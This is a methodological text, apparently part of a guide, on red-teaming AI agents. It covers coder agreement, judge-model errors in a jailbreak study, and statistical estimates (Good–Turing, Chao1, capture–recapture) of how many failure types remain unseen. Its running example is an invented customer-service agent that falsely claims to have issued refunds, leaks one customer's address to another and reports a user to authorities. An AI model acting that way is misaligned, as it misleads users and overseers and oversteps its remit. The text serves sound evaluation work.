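Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here 6 findings in 100, or 0.06. Dₑ is the expected disagreement, the chance that two answers drawn at random from all the coders' answers would differ. The two coders gave 200 answers, 14 yes and 186 no, so Dₑ is 2 × 14 × 186 / (200 × 199), or 0.131. Alpha is 1 − 0.06 / 0.131, which is again 0.54. Unlike kappa, alpha works for three or more coders and when some coders have skipped findings. With more coders, Dₒ becomes the average share of coder pairs who disagree about a finding.

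TACT requires an alpha of at least 0.7 for each code in exploratory work and suggests 0.8 where the conclusions need to be cautious. By either standard, the address type needs a clearer definition. The table also shows that at least one coder put ten findings in the type, but both coders put only four of them there.

That last fraction, 0.4, is the Jaccard similarity, which ignores codes that both coders left out. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade et al., 2026) used it for a codebook of 72 codes applied to teachers' messages to an AI assistant. An average message received two codes, so about 97% of the codes did not apply to a typical message. A measure that counted shared absences as agreement would have been very high even if the coders disagreed about the rest.

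### Why each type needs its own figure

A single agreement figure for the whole codebook mostly reflects the common types, but the rare types matter most for deciding whether to stop. Suppose two coders sort the log's 120 findings and agree on all 103 that belong to the 11 common types, and on none of the 17 that belong to the singletons and doubletons. They still agree on 86% of the findings. If the common types are roughly equal in size, kappa across all 24 types is about 0.85, which would satisfy most reviewers.

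Published agreement figures vary a good deal from one code to the next. In Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025), *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, sorted 204 passages from physics students' discussions. Kappa between the models and the human coders was 0.70 for passages about physics concepts and 0.55 for passages in which students reflected on their own thinking. The range was wider in the study of teachers' messages, where similarity between humans and models was 0.63 for "Grading", which coders can recognize from the wording, and 0.03 for "Professional Development Needs", which they usually have to infer.

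Rare types also make the coefficients unstable. In the worked case, if the coders had both said yes to one of the six findings they disputed, kappa would have risen from 0.54 to 0.64. Kappa hardly works for a singleton. It is 1 if both coders assign the same finding to the type, and 0 if only one of them assigns a finding to it, even though they agree on the other 99. For types with one or two findings, a team does better to have a second coder sort each finding from scratch and then list the disputed ones, which means checking only 17 findings in the log.

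### Should coders have to agree?

Qualitative researchers disagree about whether to measure agreement between coders. Those in the coding-reliability tradition require it. They argue that if a second trained person can't reproduce the sorting, readers have no reason to think the categories describe the data rather than the first coder's habits. Reflexive analysts such as Braun and Clarke, who also reject saturation, regard a code as one person's interpretation. They expect two thoughtful readers to notice different things, and they discuss disagreements because these may point to a meaning that neither reader had fully seen. In their view, a high kappa may show only that the team has trained its members to read alike.

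Liu and colleagues found some support for that suspicion. Three human coders trained together for three rounds before coding 2,560 messages. An education researcher who had not taken part then compared pairs of code sets for the same message, some from humans and some from AI models, without knowing who had produced them. The human coders agreed fairly well about a code for skills in English language arts, with a similarity of 0.48. But when only one set in a pair included that code, the researcher endorsed it 61% of the time if a model had applied it and 30% of the time if a human had. The humans had apparently all learned to apply the code too narrowly, which no agreement figure could have revealed. The evidence is thin, since there was only one judge and a typical code had 18 disputed cases.

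With only one coder, a team can't tell whether a second person would apply the categories differently. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested small language models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Two of the researchers independently labeled 1,200 responses as refusals, harmful compliance, harmless compliance or gibberish. Their kappa on whether a response was a refusal was 0.65. On 152 responses, one chose refusal and the other chose harmless compliance, and in 145 of these the same person chose refusal.

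The two researchers settled all their disagreements by discussion, as reflexive analysts would recommend. In 332 disputed cases, the final label matched one researcher's original label 214 times and the other's 102 times. The researchers knew whose label was whose, though not which model had written the response. Discussion can improve a definition, but it can also give more weight to the more persuasive person, and we can't tell from the final labels which happened.

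Some researchers combine the two traditions without explaining how they fit together. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) say they followed reflexive thematic analysis, but they also froze a codebook and calculated alpha for every theme.

A red team can use both approaches if it separates claims that a failure can happen from claims that depend on a count. To show that the agent can give one customer's address to another, the team needs only one finding that others can check against the account records, and it doesn't need kappa. Claims that depend on a count, such as the log's 24 types, its flattening curve or a comparison between two agents, also depend on how coders divided failures into types, so they need a frozen codebook, independent coders and agreement figures for each type.

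Discussion is more useful than measuring agreement when the team wants to explain a failure or isn't sure that it has seen one. If an agent reports a harmless ingredient to the authorities, coders may disagree about whether it misunderstood the facts, followed its instructions too literally or had too much freedom to act. Pressing them to agree would encourage them to put a strange finding in the closest existing category. A sensible order is to discuss failures while the codebook can still change, then measure agreement after freezing it.

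### Models as coders

Large audits produce more transcripts than people can sort, so teams also use AI models as coders. *To Copilot and Beyond* reports some of the highest agreement figures. The researchers asked 860 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want help from AI. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each coded every answer, writing a reason before choosing a code. A code counted if at least two models assigned it. Alpha averaged 0.94 and ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across themes.

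Those figures are weaker evidence about the original list of themes than they look, because the researchers refined, merged or dropped any theme on which the models agreed too little. The models were also coding short survey responses. A red-team transcript may run to dozens of turns, with the failure in a single tool call, and there is no reason to expect the same agreement on transcripts like that.

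Agreement among models also doesn't establish that they are right. Choudhuri and colleagues list mistaking agreement for correctness among the common pitfalls of AI-assisted coding, since a vote among coders can't expose an error they all share. They cite a study by Kohli in which nine leading model judges made such similar mistakes that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges.

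On the Stack Overflow threads, a fuller version of TACT raised the coders' median alpha from 0.77 to 0.87 but barely changed their agreement with the labels an earlier human team had given the threads. This version adds models that criticize each coder's work and a filter that shows the coders only the codes likely to apply. Agreement with the human team's labels rose from 0.71 to 0.72 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the models miss the team's labels or add labels of their own. Agreement with the researchers' own coding of 50 threads did improve, from a kappa of 0.79 to 0.85, but the two people who coded those threads had designed the procedure.

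Running one model twice is an even weaker test. When Liu and colleagues repeated the coding with four of their five models, each model's two runs agreed with a kappa of at least 0.87, but the models' similarity to the human coders averaged only 0.30. Overall, the independent judge preferred the human and model coding about equally often, choosing the human coding in 51.5% of decisive comparisons and the models' in 48.5%. But the results varied by code. For "Tiered Scaffolding", which means adapting support to students' levels, the judge endorsed 86% of the human coders' disputed uses and 27% of the models'.

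A team therefore needs some human coding that the models have not influenced, because people who see a model's suggestion first tend to shift their coding toward it. In TACT, researchers code one sample before they see any of the models' proposals, to find missing categories, and another without seeing the models' final answers, to check for errors. For a red team, a random sample would contain very few rare failures, so people would also have to check every finding that the models assign to a type with only one or two findings.

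### When the judge is wrong about the failure

Someone has to recognize a failure before anyone can sort it by type. In an automated audit, a judge model usually does this, and its mistakes are logged as findings. Chang and colleagues measured how many such mistakes occurred in their jailbreak study, published in October 2026. They collected 20 responses from each of 150 models to each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. They used WildGuard, an openly available model, to decide whether each response was a refusal, and counted any coherent response that was not a refusal as "vulnerable".

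The researchers checked the judge against human labels in two audits. The first covered 1,200 responses to prompts of many kinds, and the judge's labels matched the human labels about 88% of the time, after weighting for the sampling method. For the two sources of jailbreak prompts, however, the human coders confirmed only 58% and 60% of the judge's "vulnerable" labels. In the second audit, of 400 responses to jailbreak prompts, they confirmed 53%. The judge flagged about 98% of the real failures in that audit.

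Correcting for these errors cut the models' average vulnerability from 53% to 28%. The study's main finding hardly changed: models built from the same pretraining run still failed on more similar sets of prompts than models from separate runs on the same data. But the researchers applied the same correction to every model, with one factor for each source of prompts, and such a correction barely changes a correlation. The second audit had too few responses per training dataset to establish whether the judge erred equally on all the models. The models were also much smaller than those leading companies release, and a stronger judge might do better, so a team can't assume the 0.6 figure applies to its own audit.

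The correction works for a rate but not for a count of failure types. Suppose the log's 120 findings had come straight from a judge with a precision of 0.6 and nobody had read them. About 72 would be real. Almost all the common types would still include a real finding, but each singleton would have a 40% chance of being false, and the chance that all nine were real would be about 1%. If the errors fell at random, the team should expect about 20 real types instead of 24, but it could not tell which ones were real without reading the transcripts.

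A second judge helps decide which cases to read first. Chang and colleagues compared WildGuard with another model, Qwen3Guard. When the two agreed, they were right at least 91% of the time. When they disagreed, WildGuard was right only about 40% of the time. Reading the disputed cases would therefore catch many errors, but not those where both judges are wrong.

### Letting an algorithm find the types

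Some teams use software instead of a codebook to group failures. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that invents questions with checkable answers, puts them to a model and collects the ones it gets wrong. Another model then writes a short description of each error. The software turns each question and its error description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar failures lie close together. Including the error description is meant to stop the system from grouping failures just because they share a subject.

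A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN then groups failures that lie close together and marks isolated ones as noise. To name a group, a model reads a few typical failures from the group's center. It also reads failures from the edge, each paired with a similar question that the target answered correctly. These pairs help show where the weakness ends. Someone sorting refund errors by hand could likewise compare a failed refund with a nearly identical one that went through.

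For four models, ProbeLLM found 10 to 19 groups of failures, while failures from existing benchmarks formed two to six. Models with higher error rates had more groups, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the number of groups measures how diverse a model's failures are. But a model that fails more often also provides more failures to cluster, which could by itself produce more groups. The number of types in a log has the same weakness, since it also grows with the amount of data.

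The bigger problem for open-ended red teaming is the noise, meaning the failures that clustering leaves outside any group. Across five models, between 32% and 50% of ProbeLLM's failures were noise. Huang and colleagues treat a low noise rate as a sign of quality, which makes sense for finding recurring weaknesses to repair. But a failure type that has appeared only once can't form a dense group, however serious it is. If the algorithm needed at least three similar failures to form a group, it could recover at most 11 of the log's 24 types. The other 13 would be left in the noise, along with any errors the judge had made. A team can use clustering to draft the common entries in its codebook, but people still have to read the ungrouped failures one by one.

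## How can the failures already found show how many types are unseen?

In the log for the customer-service agent, 13 of the 24 failure types turned up only once or twice. They account for only 17 of the 120 findings, but they provide nearly all the information about how many types were missed. If the agent falsely claimed in 20 sessions to have issued a refund, the teams would have found that type however the search had gone, so its count doesn't help estimate how many types they missed. But they could easily have missed a type that turned up once, so a search that found many such types has probably missed many others.

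Ecologists reason the same way when they trap insects and want to know how many species they have not caught. They use a formula that Alan Turing worked out while breaking codes during the Second World War and that his colleague I. J. Good later published (Chiu and Chao, 2016, *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*). For a red team, findings correspond to trapped insects and failure types to species. The formula assumes that findings are independent draws and that each type's share of them stays constant. A red team that follows up its successes breaks both assumptions, so the estimates below hold for the log only if the teams searched more or less at random.

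### The chance that the next finding is new

Suppose the teams write each of the 120 findings on a card and shuffle the cards. If the order of the findings doesn't matter, any card is equally likely to end up last. The last card brings a new type only if no other card has the same type, which means that it must be one of the nine singletons. The chance of this is 9/120, or 7.5%. The 121st finding is in almost the same position as the 120th, so 7.5% is also a reasonable estimate of the missing mass, the chance that the next finding is new:

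missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of singletons and n is the number of findings. Statisticians call this formula the Good–Turing estimate. Subtracting the estimate from one gives the sample coverage, 92.5%. This is the estimated share of the agent's failures that belong to the 24 known types, with failures weighted by how often this search finds them.

The teams can make this estimate without knowing how many types exist or how common each one is. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) wrote the expected missing mass as a series. The first term is the Good–Turing estimate, and later terms use the number of types seen twice, three times and so on. Only a small remainder depends on the unknown frequencies, and it shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. For the log, the term for types seen twice is 4 divided by the 7,140 possible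 pairs of findings, which lowers the estimate from 7.5% to 7.44%.

The latest block alone gives an unreliable estimate of how often new types appear. Its 5% rate depends on a single new finding out of 20, and the block before it would have given 10%. Even a block with nothing new would be weak evidence that the search is finished, because with a missing mass of 7.5%, there is a 21% chance that the next 20 findings would include no new types.

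### From missing mass to a number of types

The unseen types together make up an estimated 7.5% of failures, which could mean one fairly common type or hundreds of rare ones. To estimate how many there are, the teams need to know how common a typical unseen type is, and the singletons are the closest guide to that.

Each singleton makes up 1/120 of the log, or 0.83%, but this tends to overstate how common singletons are, because some are rarer types that happened to turn up. The card argument gives a better estimate. A finding that repeats a singleton turns it into a doubleton, so the chance that the next finding does this is roughly the share of cards that belong to doubletons. The four doubletons account for 8 of the 120 cards, or 6.7%. Divided among the nine singletons, that is an average of 0.74% each.

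If unseen types were as common as singletons, it would take about ten of them (7.5% divided by 0.74%) to make up the missing mass. In symbols, the same division gives f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of doubletons. Unseen types are on average rarer than singletons, so there should be at least this many. Adding them to the types already found gives an estimate called Chao1, after the statistician Anne Chao:

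richness ≥ 24 + 9² / (2 × 4) = 24 + 81/8 ≈ 34

The formal version concerns averages over many searches of the same length. If f₀ is the number of unseen types and E means the average, then

E(f₀) ≥ ((n − 1) / n) × E(f₁)² / (2E(f₂))

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a general rule about sums of products. With 120 findings, the factor (n − 1)/n makes almost no difference. The bound applies to averages, so the estimate from a single log can exceed the true number.

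The true number can also be far above the estimate. On average, each of the two invented agents below would produce a log with about 24 types, including about nine singletons and four doubletons.

| | Agent with 34 types | Agent with 441 types |
|---|---|---|
| Common types | 9 | 6 |
| Less common types | 25, each 0.74% of failures | 15, each 1.7% of failures |
| Very rare types | None | 420, each 0.01% of failures |
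| Unseen after 120 findings | About 10 | About 417 |
| Missing mass | About 7.5% | About 7.5% |

The Good–Turing estimate is right for both agents. Chao1 is right for the agent with 34 types but undercounts the other agent's types by more than 400, because nearly all of that agent's unseen types are far rarer than the 0.74% that Chao1 assumes. A team can therefore estimate how soon the next new type will appear more reliably than how many types there are.

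For the near future, the two estimates can be combined. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives this formula for the number of new types in the next m findings, with f₀ now standing for Chao1's estimate of the unseen types:

new types ≈ f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n × f₀ + f₁))ᵐ]

With f₀ at 10.1, the teams should expect about 1.4 new types in the next 20 findings. This is slightly less than the 1.5 they would get by multiplying 20 by 7.5%, because each new type found reduces the missing mass.

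### How wrong the estimates could be

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, quote a guarantee for the Good–Turing estimate that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true missing mass by no more than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

The guarantee holds for any number of types with any frequencies, provided the findings are independent draws from one fixed distribution. At 95% confidence (γ = 0.05) and with 120 findings, the permitted error is about 0.47, so the teams can conclude only that the missing mass is below about 55%. Bringing the permitted error down to 0.05 would take about 10,300 findings, which few red teams will ever log.

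A bound that holds for any set of frequencies is much wider than the error a team should usually expect. A common approximation of the standard error, based on the counts in the log, is √(f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂) / n. This comes to 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 14%.

Another method, the bootstrap, finds an interval by simulation. The analyst builds an artificial agent that has the 24 known types and about ten unseen ones, draws thousands of logs of 120 findings from it, and repeats the calculation for each log. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The artificial agent is needed because samples drawn from the original log could not contain an unseen type.

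Chao also derived an interval for richness, the total number of types. It treats the logarithm of the estimated number of unseen types as roughly normally distributed, so the lower end stays above the 24 types already found and the upper end can lie much further from the estimate. For the failure log, the interval runs from about 26 types to 69. One finding can change the estimate noticeably. If one singleton had turned up a second time in place of some common failure, Chao1 would be 30 instead of 34.

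These intervals account for chance in which findings turned up, but they assume that unseen types are about as common as the formulas suggest. The agent with 441 types would typically produce the same log, yet 441 is far outside the range of 26 to 69. McAllester and Ortiz's guarantee also covers that agent, but it applies only to the missing mass. No log can put an upper limit on the number of types without some assumption about how rare a type can be.

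Replacing Good–Turing with a better estimator reduces the error only a little. Lee and Böhme used a search algorithm to look for, in each sample, an estimator of missing mass with a smaller expected error than Good–Turing. The search succeeded in over 96% of runs with at least as many draws as types. The mean squared error was about 80% of Good–Turing's, so the typical error was about a tenth smaller.

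### How coding errors change the estimates

Because the estimates depend on so few findings, they also depend on how coders classified each one. The table shows how the estimates would change if a second reader corrected some of the codes in the log.

| What the second reader finds | Types found | Singletons | Doubletons | Missing mass | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sorting was right | 24 | 9 | 4 | 7.5% | 34 |
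| Two singletons are the same type | 23 | 7 | 5 | 5.8% | 28 |
| Three singletons are copies of common types | 21 | 6 | 4 | 5% | 25.5 |
| Three findings filed under common types are each a new type | 27 | 12 | 4 | 10% | 45 |

Moving three singletons into common types recodes only 2.5% of the findings but cuts the estimated number of unseen types by more than half.

Biologists have the same problem when they count microbes by sequencing DNA. A misread sequence looks like a new species that appears once, and singletons can make up more than 60% of the apparent species in a sample. Chiu and Chao's remedy is to ignore the observed singletons and estimate their true number from the species seen two, three and four times, since an error is unlikely to produce the same false species repeatedly. For large samples, their formula amounts to

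true singletons ≈ 4f₂² / (3f₃) − f₂f₃ / (2f₄)

where f₃ and f₄ are the numbers of species seen three and four times.

The log is too small for this correction. Suppose it has two types with three findings each and two with four. The formula then gives 8.7 singletons, close to the nine observed. Adding a third type with three findings lowers the result to 4.1, which would suggest that about half the singletons were mistakes. An insect study, *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights*, used the method to remove surplus singletons at random, but the researchers had to adjust the procedure because sparse samples sometimes gave negative results. A red team with nine singletons can reread all nine. It should also reread some findings in common types, because errors there hide singletons.

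### A test on software

Fuzzing tests software automatically by feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checking for crashes. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treated it as a survey of species in which each input is an individual and its species is the path it takes through the program's code. Böhme added the ecologists' estimates to AFL, a widely used fuzzer, and first tried them on a library that decodes images.

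After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had occurred once and 70 twice. The Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370. After 24 hours, 95 paths had occurred once and 42 twice, and the estimate had fallen to about 5,200. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, well below the 12-hour estimate but above the 24-hour one. The estimated total was then 5,408.

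The Good–Turing estimate changed much more smoothly than an estimate based on the time since the last discovery. The time-based estimate could change by four orders of magnitude in seconds. After 24 hours, the fuzzer had found only about 150 new paths in half a day, but it had found the latest one 31 seconds earlier.

In the main evaluation, Böhme ran the fuzzer ten times for 100 hours on each of six programs. The average error in the estimated number of paths fell to within 10% in the first 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two. After 18 hours, predictions of how many paths a run would have found up to four hours later were within 2% on average. These are good results, but the true number of paths was unknown, so Böhme had to judge each estimate of the total against the figure for the same run at 100 hours.

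In a longer experiment, Chao1's estimate of the total was too low. On libxml2, a library for reading structured documents, the fuzzer found an average of 6,672 paths in 48 hours, and Chao1 implied a total of about 9,900. Böhme let these runs continue to 800 hours, and by then they had found an average of 10,846. Between 48 and 100 hours, the runs found almost a thousand new paths, but the estimated share found fell slightly, from 67% to 66%. Böhme attributes such underestimates to large numbers of rare paths with very unequal frequencies, as in the agent with 441 types.

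Some discovery curves flattened and then jumped. In one run on the image library, the number of paths found rose suddenly from about 2,000 to 2,500 after about 65 hours. A fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code and builds on them, so one lucky input, such as one containing the exact number that marks a certain file format, can lead to many new paths. The singletons collected before such a jump cannot be used to predict it.

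Böhme's results support using the formulas on red-team logs, but they don't justify expecting the same accuracy, because the fuzzer had millions of inputs and the teams have 120 findings. Software also assigned every input to a path by a fixed rule, whereas human coders can disagree about a finding's type. Böhme counted every input, harmless or not, but the log contains only failures. A missing mass of 7.5% therefore means about one new type in 13 findings, or in about 270 sessions if the teams need 20 sessions to produce one finding.

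In both fields, the estimates cover only failures that the test can recognize. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* gives the example of a fuzzer that can detect memory errors but not attacks that give a user extra privileges, so it records nothing even if it triggers such an attack. Similarly, a failure type that the judge model never flags will not appear among the singletons, however common it is.

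### Unseen answers from language models

Researchers have recently applied the same estimates to language models, though mostly to what models know or might answer. Kalai and colleagues used singletons to explain why models invent facts. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear there exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. This is because the number of facts a model has seen once indicates how many it has never seen, and it can't work out arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from other facts.

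McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, used samples much smaller than the log. Researchers often check whether a model is guessing by asking it the same question about ten times, grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how widely they spread. This measure, semantic entropy, comes out too low when the ten answers miss some of the possible meanings. McCabe and colleagues tested corrections on five small models and four sets of questions, taking the entropy of 100 answers as the true value. In all 20 combinations, a correction based on Good–Turing reduced the error, and a version that also used another estimate of the number of meanings reduced it further. On biomedical questions to one model, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 1.31 with the first correction and to 0.73 with the second.

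Their formula estimates the number of meanings by dividing the number seen by the sample coverage. It is less suitable for a red team because it is accurate only if all types are about equally common. In the log, the types found account for an estimated 92.5% of failures, and the formula assumes they are also 92.5% of all types. It therefore gives 26 types, compared with Chao1's 34. The formula also fails when every answer has a different meaning, because the estimated coverage is then zero.

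*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) examines how unstable such estimates are in small samples. In its worked example, a model answered one question 15 times with six meanings, three of which appeared once and two twice. Good–Turing gave a missing mass of 0.20, close to the true value of 0.21. The researchers had divided that 0.21 equally among 21 unseen meanings, so five more answers should reveal about one new meaning. Chao's formula gave 2.25 unseen meanings. The researchers count this as an overestimate for the next five answers, but as an estimate of all unseen meanings it is too low by a factor of nine.

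Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves the estimated missing mass toward 50% when singletons dominate the sample. In 360 experiments on artificial data and text, it was often more stable than other methods. On the artificial data, however, its estimates of missing mass were about as good as plain Good–Turing's. For the log, it would change the 7.5% by less than half a percentage point.

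In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used a method called KnowSum to estimate how many mathematical theorems each of nine models could name. They asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 theorems, checked the names against reference sites and merged names that led to the same page. They then estimated how many more theorems would appear if they asked 100 times as often. By this estimate, the models had named between 19% and 84% of the theorems they could produce. Counting the unseen theorems also changed the ranking. GPT-3.5 had named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189).

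### Why long-range forecasts fail

KnowSum's forecasts extrapolate very far beyond the data, and some can't be right because they give a category fewer items than one of its subcategories. For the model Mistral 7B, it estimated a total of 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. For DeepSeek-V3, it estimated 241 theorems but only 203 items in a broader category that included theorems.

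The formula on which KnowSum builds shows how this can happen. If a team extends its search by t times its current length, the Good–Toulmin estimate of the number of new types is

t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − t⁴ × f₄ + …

For the next 20 findings, t is 1/6. The first two terms are 1.5 and 0.11, and their difference is again 1.4. Later terms hardly matter. For the next 1,200 findings, t is 10. The first two terms are 90 and 400, each type found three times adds 1,000, and each type found four times subtracts 10,000. One miscoded finding would change the answer by thousands of types. Li and colleagues use a smoothed version that gives less weight to the later terms, but it can't add information missing from the sample.

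Ecologists usually forecast no further than a doubling of the sample. For the log of 120 findings, Böhme's formula gives about six more types in the next 120. *STADS* also cites a proof by Orlitsky and colleagues that reliable forecasts are possible up to about log n times the original sample size n, but no further. The limit is roughly five times the sample for 120 findings and 13 times for the 600,000 theorem names requested from each model, far below KnowSum's factor of 100.

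Some researchers instead assume that a discovery curve follows a simple law and use that law to extend the curve. Each doubling of the search adds the same number of types under a logarithmic law, and multiplies the total number found by the same factor under a power law. Vocabulary in a growing collection of text follows a power law, known as Heaps' law, with an exponent of about 0.4 to 0.6. In the table below, both curves pass through the log's first and last points, which gives the power law an exponent of 0.44.

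| Findings | Types in the log | Logarithmic law | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 40 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 60 | 19 | 19 | 18 |
| 80 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| 100 | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| 120 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 240 | – | 29 | 32 |
| 1,200 | – | 41 | 65 |
| 12,000 | – | 57 | 178 |

Both curves stay within about one type of the logged counts, and chance could easily cause a difference of that size. But after 12,000 findings, the power law predicts three times as many types as the logarithmic law. A team looking for 50 types would need about 4,300 findings under the logarithmic law and about 650 under the power law. If the agent has only 34 types, as Chao1 estimates, the team would never find 50.

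In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) assume that language models' errors follow a logarithmic law. They apply this law only within a fixed deployment, such as one company's customer-support agent, where the tasks, tools and standards for judging errors stay the same. They argue that new kinds of error can keep appearing without limit in unrestricted use. Their evidence comes from published lists of error categories. One list has 17 categories for errors from 83 models on 35 datasets, and they estimate that there were about 10,000 or more of these errors.

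One estimate from such counts is that the number of types rises by at most 1.85 each time the number of errors grows by a factor of about 2.7. At that maximum rate, finding five more types takes about 15 times as many errors, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. But a power law that starts from one type at the first error can also pass through the same count of 17 types in 10,000 errors, and under it, finding five more types takes only 2.3 times as many errors.

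Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, writing that their "endpoint counts are not discovery curves", since each list gives the number of categories at only one sample size. The invented log shows that an endpoint can mislead. A logarithmic curve that starts at zero and passes through 24 types at 120 findings would give 15 types at 20 findings, but the teams had found 11. The counts in the lists also depend on how finely the compilers divided the errors.

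According to Arbuzov and colleagues, no one had published a discovery curve for any list of language-model errors as of May 2026. A team with a large log could produce one by drawing random subsamples of different sizes and counting the types in each with a single codebook. The team would need far more than 120 findings to tell the two laws apart, because even at 240 findings the laws' predictions differ by only about three types.

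## What does the overlap between separate red teams reveal?

Estimates from singletons and doubletons are less reliable when testers follow up their successes. Comparing teams' lists avoids this problem because each list includes a type only once, however often the team found it. In the invented log, team A found 18 types, team B found 15, and nine were on both lists.

### From turtles to failure types

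Biologists use the same comparison to estimate the number of animals in a population. In an example from the encyclopedia article *Mark and recapture*, a biologist catches 10 turtles in a lake, paints their backs and releases them. A week later she catches 15 turtles, and five are painted. If a third of all the turtles are painted, as in her second catch, the lake has about 30.

For the customer-service agent, team A's types are the painted turtles and team B's search is the second visit. Nine of team B's 15 types, or 60%, were also on team A's list. If team B's types are a fair sample, team A found about 60% of all the types, and 18 is 60% of 30. In symbols:

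N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 18 × 15 / 9 = 30

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of types each team found, and m is the number both found. Together the teams have found 24 types, so about six are missing, compared with Chao1's estimate of ten. Multiplying the number of types only team A found by the number only team B found, then dividing by the number both found, also gives six (9 × 6 / 9).

Statisticians call this the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, and the general method capture–recapture. According to *On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling*, Laplace first derived it and used it in 1786 to estimate the population of France. Geer (2015) applied it to computer security, noting that others had used it to correct the US census for uncounted people.

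The formula is unreliable when the lists share few types, and it fails completely when they share none. In 1951, Douglas Chapman published a correction:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 19 × 16 / 10 − 1 = 29.4

A small example shows why adding the ones helps. Suppose an agent has four failure types and each team finds two at random. The teams share no types with probability 1/6, one type with probability 4/6 and two types with probability 1/6. Lincoln–Petersen gives estimates of infinity, 4 and 2 in these cases, so it has no finite average. Chapman's formula gives 8, 3.5 and 2, and their weighted average is exactly 4. The average from Chapman's formula always equals the true number of types if the lengths of the two lists add up to at least that number.

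One pair of lists can still be far from the average. The usual standard error for Chapman's estimate is

√[(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))]

The standard error for the log is 3.9, which gives a 95% interval of about 22 to 37 failure types. The teams already know of 24, so the interval is consistent with zero to about 13 missing types.

### When the estimate is wrong

Capture–recapture assumes a closed population, which here means the agent's failure types don't change while the teams work. Suppose a developer fixed three of the nine shared types before team B started. Team B would then have found 12 types, six of them on team A's list, and the estimate would rise to 36 even though the agent had improved.

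The coders must also match types correctly across the two lists. If one of the nine matches was a mistake, the estimate rises from 30 to 34. If the coders overlooked one match, it falls to 27.

The teams must search independently, so that one team's discovery of a type doesn't change the other team's chance of finding it. If team A shares its findings and team B tries to reproduce them, the overlap grows and the estimate falls toward the 24 types already known. If a manager assigns refunds to team A and privacy to team B, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. With only three types in common, it would be 90. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, describe a similar problem in counting citations in mathematics textbooks. An author can cite a result by its label or its name and doesn't need to use both, so searches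 for labels and names overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

Even teams that never communicate can produce a misleading overlap, because some failures are easier for everyone to find. On average, the teams would get the same lists from either of the two invented agents below.

| | Agent with 30 types | Agent with 70 types |
|---|---|---|
| Types | 30, equally hard to find | 10 easy, 60 hard |
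| Team A's chance of finding a type | 60% | 90% if easy, 15% if hard |
| Team B's chance of finding a type | 50% | 90% if easy, 10% if hard |
| Types team A finds | 18 | 9 easy + 9 hard = 18 |
| Types team B finds | 15 | 9 easy + 6 hard = 15 |
| Types both find | 9 | 8.1 easy + 0.9 hard = 9 |
| Lincoln–Petersen estimate | 30 | 30 |

For the agent with 70 types, the teams would think they had missed six types when they had missed 46. Nearly all the overlap comes from the ten easy types, so it indicates how thoroughly the teams have searched for easy types. Applying the formula separately to easy and hard types would give the correct totals, 10 and 60. But the teams don't know in advance which types are hard, and with only about one hard type on both lists, the estimate for the hard types would be very unstable.

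Two teams testing the same agent will probably both start with the obvious requests, so unless they have divided the work, a manager should treat 30 as closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

### Software inspections and security audits

Software engineers adopted the method to decide whether to inspect a document again before writing code from it. Several inspectors read the same document, and each inspector's list of defects counts as one capture. Takamatsu and colleagues trace this use to a 1992 paper by Eick and colleagues, who tried it on 13 reviews of software requirements and designs but did not know the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues later ran experiments on four documents with 15 to 29 known defects each, so they could compare the estimates with the true counts.

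In 2004, Petersson and colleagues reviewed ten years of such research. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, cites that review and the 1992 paper for the method's main weakness in inspections, which is that the lists are not independent. Inspectors who read the same document with the same checklist are likely to overlook the same omission.

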